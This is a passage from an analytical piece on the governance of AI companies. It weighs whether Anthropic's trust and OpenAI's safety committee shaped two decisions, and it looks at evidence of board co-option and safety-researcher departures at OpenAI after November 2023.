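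No document shows whether the mission body's judgement influenced either decision. Anthropic's trust had a right to be consulted, but its advice is unknown. OpenAI's committee had a veto, but nobody has said whether it played a part. Dated minutes or a short public statement from the trustees or the committee could settle whether they influenced the decisions.

Other evidence from OpenAI fits the indicators better. Co-option rose from 20% to 83% after November 2023, and Lawfare notes that almost half of the company's AI safety researchers left after the original board was replaced. Many might have left anyway, since other laboratories were hiring and some disagreements predated the new board. But one would expect this order of events if the new directors were less willing to challenge Altman. This evidence also involves many people's choices over a long period, unlike the two decisions in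 2026.
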